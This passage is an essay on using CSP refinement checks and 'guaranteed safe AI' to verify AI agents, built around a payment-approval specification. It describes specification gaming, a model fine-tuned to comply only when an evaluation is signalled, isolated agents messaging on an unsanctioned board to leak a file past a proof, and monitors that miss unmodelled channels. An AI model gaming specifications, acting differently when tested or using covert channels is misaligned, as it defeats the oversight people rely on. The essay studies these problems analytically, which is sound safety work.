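This works as long as the readings only forbid actions, since an agent can always do less, but it can fail when they also require actions. Suppose the rules require the agent to confirm important payments with the user and forbid it from bothering the user about trivial ones. If one reader considers 30 euros important and another considers it trivial, an agent handling a 30-euro payment request must ask the user under the first reading and must not ask under the second.

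Researchers have begun to measure such disagreement. In 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another, and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The models' answers diverged significantly on more than 70,000 of the requests. The companies train their models on different principles, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of any one document's wording. In a more direct test, three language models each judged whether one set of answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, and they agreed only moderately. Some of their disagreement may be error. A refinement checker, by contrast, always returns the same verdict for the same two processes.

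### Incomplete contracts

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued in 2018 that no one can write down everything an AI system should do, for the same reasons that no one can write a complete contract. The parties can't foresee every situation, describing those they do foresee takes time and money, and a court can't verify everything that matters to them. One of their examples is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker would walk around the vase even if the employment contract didn't mention it, because law and custom fill the gaps in the contract, but the robot has no access to either.

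If 20 circumstances could each affect whether a payment is proper, such as a disputed invoice or a supplier in bankruptcy, they can combine in about a million ways. An author who had to settle each combination would never finish. Even if a language model wrote the million clauses overnight, somebody would still have to check them.

But a partial specification can still be useful. SPEC covers only eight events, none of which involve vases, but its guarantee is complete for those eight. It forbids payment without approval in every situation, including those its author never imagined. The author can also add rules one at a time by running them in parallel, as with GUARD, the component that blocks web access after the agent has read a file. Each rule restricts only the events in its own alphabet, so the effort of writing them grows with the number of rules rather than the number of combinations.

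The rules can still conflict. Suppose the company adds a rule against payments at weekends. If *pay* were the only event the specification allowed after an approval, an approval on a Saturday would leave the agent with no permitted event until Monday. SPEC avoids this because it also allows the agent to report *failed*. Since any new rule could cause a deadlock like this, each one requires another check, which a machine can do.

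Economists' answer to incomplete contracts is to settle in advance who decides when something unforeseen happens. The external choice between *approve* and *deny* gives that decision to the approver, who may know that the invoice is disputed or the supplier bankrupt, so SPEC doesn't need to mention either. This shifts part of the work from the author to the approver, who has to look at every payment. That is worthwhile for five payments a day, but with five thousand the approver will soon want an "always allow" button, and somebody will have to write down which payments it covers.

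## How much of alignment does refinement capture?

Suppose someone has specified which payments the "always allow" button covers, and a checker has confirmed that the whole system refines that specification. How much of the alignment problem has the company solved? The most hopeful answer comes from researchers who want every powerful AI system to have this kind of guarantee.

### Guaranteed safe AI

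*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

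The payment example has all three on a small scale. SPEC is the specification, FDR is the verifier, and the processes for the approver and the payment service make up the world model. If H contains the events that the specification doesn't mention, the guarantee has the form

`SPEC ⊑ (AGENT ∥ WORLD) \ H`

The definition includes a world model because people usually care about outcomes. "The agent reports every payment" concerns only the agent's own events, but whether the landlord has the rent by the third of the month also depends on the bank.

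People are probably the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and making the verifier check each possibility. CSP's internal choice does this, and their references on the subject include the work of Brookes, Hoare and Roscoe:

`APPROVER = ask → ((approve → APPROVER) ⊓ (deny → APPROVER))`

A proof that uses this process also covers an approver who says yes to everything.

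Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. On a scale from 0 to 7, SPEC would reach level 3, the level for hand-written rules about limited properties. A specification at level 7 would encode everything humans might want in every context. The verifier does much better, since a proof that rules out every violation in the model reaches level 9 out of 10. Level 10 only adds that people can read the proof.

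Dalrymple and colleagues base part of their case on older branches of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. AI developers still rely mostly on tests. ChatGPT was tested for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want to require developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to demonstrate safety. Max Tegmark, a co-author, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, proposing to outlaw artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as the law forbids selling drugs without them.

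ARIA, a British research funding agency, has been trying to put the idea into practice since 2024. It hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs. AI then advanced faster than expected, and ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced a change of course, though the agency's convictions stayed the same. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised models to building general tools for modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

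### Finding the fault

Refinement gives this programme an exact meaning for "meets the specification", with a counterexample whenever the answer is no. It also helps to assign responsibility after an accident. Suppose that the operator's log of a harmful run shows the trace t:

| Finding | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| SPEC forbids t, but the model of the system can perform it | Somebody deployed a system that fails its check |
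| SPEC forbids t, and the model of the system can't perform it | The model describes the system wrongly |
| SPEC permits t, which records the harmful event | The specification is too weak |
| SPEC permits t, but the harmful event is missing from it | The alphabet is too small |

A program can replay t through the two graphs, but a person has to judge whether t records the harm. Investigating a trained model is usually harder, because the fault could lie in the reward, the training data or how the model generalised from them. The table works only for harm that a single run reveals, so it wouldn't expose the agent that fails only the invoices of one supplier's competitors.

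### Specification gaming

A system games its specification when it satisfies the letter of it in a way that the author didn't want. SHIRKER does this by reporting a failure after every approval, and so did the language model that earned a high reward at the philosophers' table without eating. If W is the set of behaviours that people would accept, gaming means that

`behaviours(IMPL) ⊆ behaviours(SPEC)  but  behaviours(IMPL) ⊈ W`

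The refinement check does not include W, so it succeeds. Dalrymple and colleagues are aware of this, and they list the gap between what people specify and what they intend first among their reasons to worry about advanced AI.

Defenders of refinement can reply that the fault now has an address. It is in a short text that people can read and repair, as SPEC3 repaired the rule that SHIRKER had exploited. This is a real advantage, but it helps only those who survive the accident, so it would be better to find the fault beforehand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ. For CSP, a refinement checker already does this. Take SPEC and WEAK, the version that somebody loosened so that an agent with an old approval would pass:

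```
WEAK ⊑T SPEC   holds
SPEC ⊑T WEAK   fails, with the trace ⟨request, pay⟩
```

Someone who has never heard of CSP can say whether an agent should be allowed to pay immediately after a request. But the method can't find a mistake that both candidates share, so it won't reveal that both of these permit SHIRKER.

A specification also arguably invites less gaming than a reward does. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. With a reward, more is always better, so a system under training keeps pushing towards whatever extreme the formula overrates. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, which relieves this pressure because an agent that already refines SPEC gains nothing by trying to refine it further.

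That is true of SPEC, but the agent presumably has another objective too, such as closing as many requests per day as possible, and it will pursue that objective with whatever choices SPEC leaves open. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning. Knowing where the fault lies is probably enough for a payment company, which can refund a customer and fix the rule, but it helps much less when the first mistake could be irreversible.

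### Same behaviour, different aims

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, instead defines alignment by an AI's motives. An AI system A is aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", which researchers now usually call intent alignment. The definition doesn't depend on A's knowledge or ability. For example, A is still aligned if it buys apples because it believes H likes them, even though H actually prefers oranges.

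Each definition accepts some cases that the other rejects. An agent that misreads 150 euros as 510 may be trying its best, yet it violates any specification that fixes the amount. An agent that would gladly steal can be part of a system with only permitted traces if a monitor blocks every unapproved payment. CSP does not represent this agent's goals. If two processes refine each other, they have the same behaviours, and the theory treats them as equal.

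The obvious reply is that behaviour is what does the harm. A would-be thief who can't take anything, in any circumstances, takes nothing. But the reply needs those words "in any circumstances", which tests can't supply. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats the matter as a problem of statistical inference. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about what governs a model's behaviour everywhere, and let D range over the results that a given set of tests could produce. If

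`P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)  for every D`

then no result can favour one hypothesis over the other, even if they predict opposite behaviour outside the tests. This can easily happen when the model responds to signs that it is being tested. As an existence proof, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned the small model Llama-3.2-3B so that it complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and diverged when the prompt conveyed the same thing only implicitly. Ordinary supervised training on harmless content was enough.

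A refinement check covers more behaviour than the tests do. TWOFACED is the agent that behaves well only in a sandbox, and the check also searches its *live* branch and finds the unapproved payment. Nobody has a process like TWOFACED that describes a real language model, but a proof that replaces the model with an arbitrary internal choice holds whatever the model's aims are.

The agent's aims still matter for behaviour the proof doesn't cover, such as how it uses the choices the specification leaves open, how it words its reports, and how it responds to events nobody modelled. Christiano's aligned assistant would also decide for itself whether to ask H about apples and oranges, by weighing how much the decision matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. Nobody knows how to express this judgement as a CSP formula, and it is a large part of what people want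 from an assistant.

Intent alignment has its own difficulty because nobody can check for it. Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system. One can't simply infer a system's motives from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for having children, for example, but not every human is trying to have them.

### Events that nobody modelled

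In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on a shared, unsanctioned board, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. To see what such a board does to a proof, suppose that a company lets one agent read confidential files and another browse the web:

`FILER = read → FILER`

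`SURFER = fetch → SURFER`

Together they can perform ⟨read, fetch⟩. The author of the specification permits this trace, because the agent that fetches has read nothing confidential. But if the two agents can also post messages to each other, the real system is more like this:

`FILER = read → post → FILER`

`SURFER = post → fetch → SURFER`

The system can perform ⟨read, post, fetch⟩, in which the web request may carry the file's contents. If *post* is outside the alphabet, the recorded trace is still ⟨read, fetch⟩, so the system refines its specification even when the request leaks the file's contents.

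One answer is to avoid relying on isolation. GUARD, the component that blocks every *fetch* after the first *read*, can supervise both agents at once, whatever private channels they have, but the browsing agent then becomes useless as soon as the other agent reads a file. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for the same kind of caution in general. They require a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification, and they would rather include too much than too little.

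Ammann's programme would also check, while a system runs, whether observations are consistent with the model of the system's environment, and raise an alarm if the model can't explain an event. This would catch a strange network connection if somebody had thought to monitor the network, but it would miss messages on an unmonitored channel because there would be no observations to compare with the model.

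The missing channel may even be physical. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose extending the proofs to processors, memory and sensors. That would usefully extend the model, but no theorem about a model can show that its alphabet of events is complete, because any missing events are outside the model.

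### Can anyone model the world?

Critics of formal verification take this further and argue that a proof concerns symbols, never the world. One of them is Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular library for testing Python programs on random inputs and likes formal verification where it is suitable. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and sees a substantial gap between each and the next. On this view, guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, since its supporters now have to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out which threats to worry about and why.

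The critics' best example comes from biology. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each product is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the necessary progress in microbiology would take roughly a thousand years. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws, so somebody would have to measure them.

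Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The guarantee weakens as n grows, as it does for an agent that occasionally skips the approval, and ε itself has to be estimated because no proof provides it.

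They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system capable of carrying out complicated plans against humanity would need one. Stated that generally, the argument seems to me to prove too little, since an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas the verifier's model has to be right about all of them.

Their most general answer is that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

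It is often better to choose an easier specification. Proving that a machine makes only harmless DNA may not be feasible, but Dalrymple and colleagues consider a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens an easy early target. That proof requires a comparison with a list and very little biology, although it wouldn't rule out new pathogens. Software is easier still. Ammann recalls a project of the US defence research agency DARPA in which professional testers made sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The verified components, including seL4, withstood the attacks, though no one had proved that the helicopter couldn't crash in a storm.

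Another objection is that AI can help with this work only once it is already dangerous. That worry largely no longer applies to proofs, since AI systems now write them in bulk and at little expense. There is much less evidence that AI can produce trustworthy models of cells or societies.

A proof also has to apply to the system that is actually running. Anyone can recheck a proof that a payment system refines SPEC, but a customer using the system over the internet can't tell whether the operator has since switched off the monitor. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems and hopes that cryptography and research on securing supply chains will help. Until they do, someone has to keep inspecting the system.

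### Specifications that age

Even a perfect specification may not stay perfect. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri 2026, first appeared December 2025) argues that no fixed encoding of human values can keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous. The essay combines three problems from philosophy. Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality conflict, and there may be no common scale for weighing them. And a powerful system changes the world, so the concepts in its specification no longer fit.

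The first two objections have limited force against a specification like SPEC. Someone with authority over the money set the approval rule, rather than inferring it from data about people's choices. A set of permitted traces also doesn't have to rank liberty against equality, because it can leave hard cases to the approver. Spizzirri replies to this last point that human judgement on every decision doesn't scale, which is fair.

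The third problem is more serious. In one of Spizzirri's examples, designers build an assistant to obtain consent, by which they mean explicit approval. Users come to trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. SPEC represents these approvals with the same event, *approve*, as earlier ones, so every proof about it remains valid even though an approval may no longer show that a person considered the payment.

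Spizzirri doesn't conclude that people should stop writing specifications. The trap applies when people stop revising a specification in response to what it governs. Even then, the specification is often adequate for a limited tool under outside supervision, which describes the payment agent fairly well. Refinement can also make revision more orderly. If SPEC ⊑ NEW, every system that refines NEW also refines SPEC, so the old guarantees still hold. If the check fails, the counterexample shows something that the old specification forbids and the new one would permit, and people can discuss it before they agree to the revision.

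The timing of a revision needs care too. Suppose that the specification may change at any moment:

`SPEC △ (revise → NEW)`

If *revise* happens between *pay* and *done*, the agent has sent the money and no longer has to tell the user. It is safer to offer *revise* only between requests and to prevent the agent from performing it. These restrictions don't determine when a revision is due, so somebody still has to notice that approvals have become a formality.

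### Which questions would each side leave to a proof?

Some questions have no general proof procedure, even when everyone agrees on the rules. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must decide from the code whether each may run. One program searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

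Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook with machine-checkable evidence can certify all the safe programs and no others. Violations are easier to confirm, because running an unsafe program for long enough will reveal the forbidden action. For rules about keeping secrets or eventually answering every request, no complete method exists for confirming either compliance or violation.

The theorem doesn't contradict the checks on SPEC, because it covers programs with unlimited time and memory, while FDR searches finite models. A gatekeeper also doesn't have to classify every program. It can admit only those that come with a proof, though it will then reject some that are safe. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that hard cases rarely arise by accident, but an adversary could still construct them on purpose.

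Within these limits, supporters and critics of guaranteed safe AI agree on more than their titles suggest:

| Question | Supporters | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Can the modelled agent pay without approval? | A proof decides it | A proof decides it |
| Is the risk to people below an agreed limit? | A proof can decide it, relative to a world model | Any answer is an estimate |
| Is this the system that the proof describes? | Verified hardware and cryptography may help | Somebody has to inspect it |
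| Is the specification what people want? | People have to deliberate | People have to decide |

Someone who defines alignment by intent would also accept the first row, but would add that it doesn't establish what the agent is trying to do. Supporters of guarantees can leave that question open because their proofs are meant to hold even for a system whose inner workings nobody understands.

The main dispute is over the second row, and it depends on how small ε is. More proofs won't resolve it, because ε has to be measured by comparing the world models' predictions with what happens and counting the errors.
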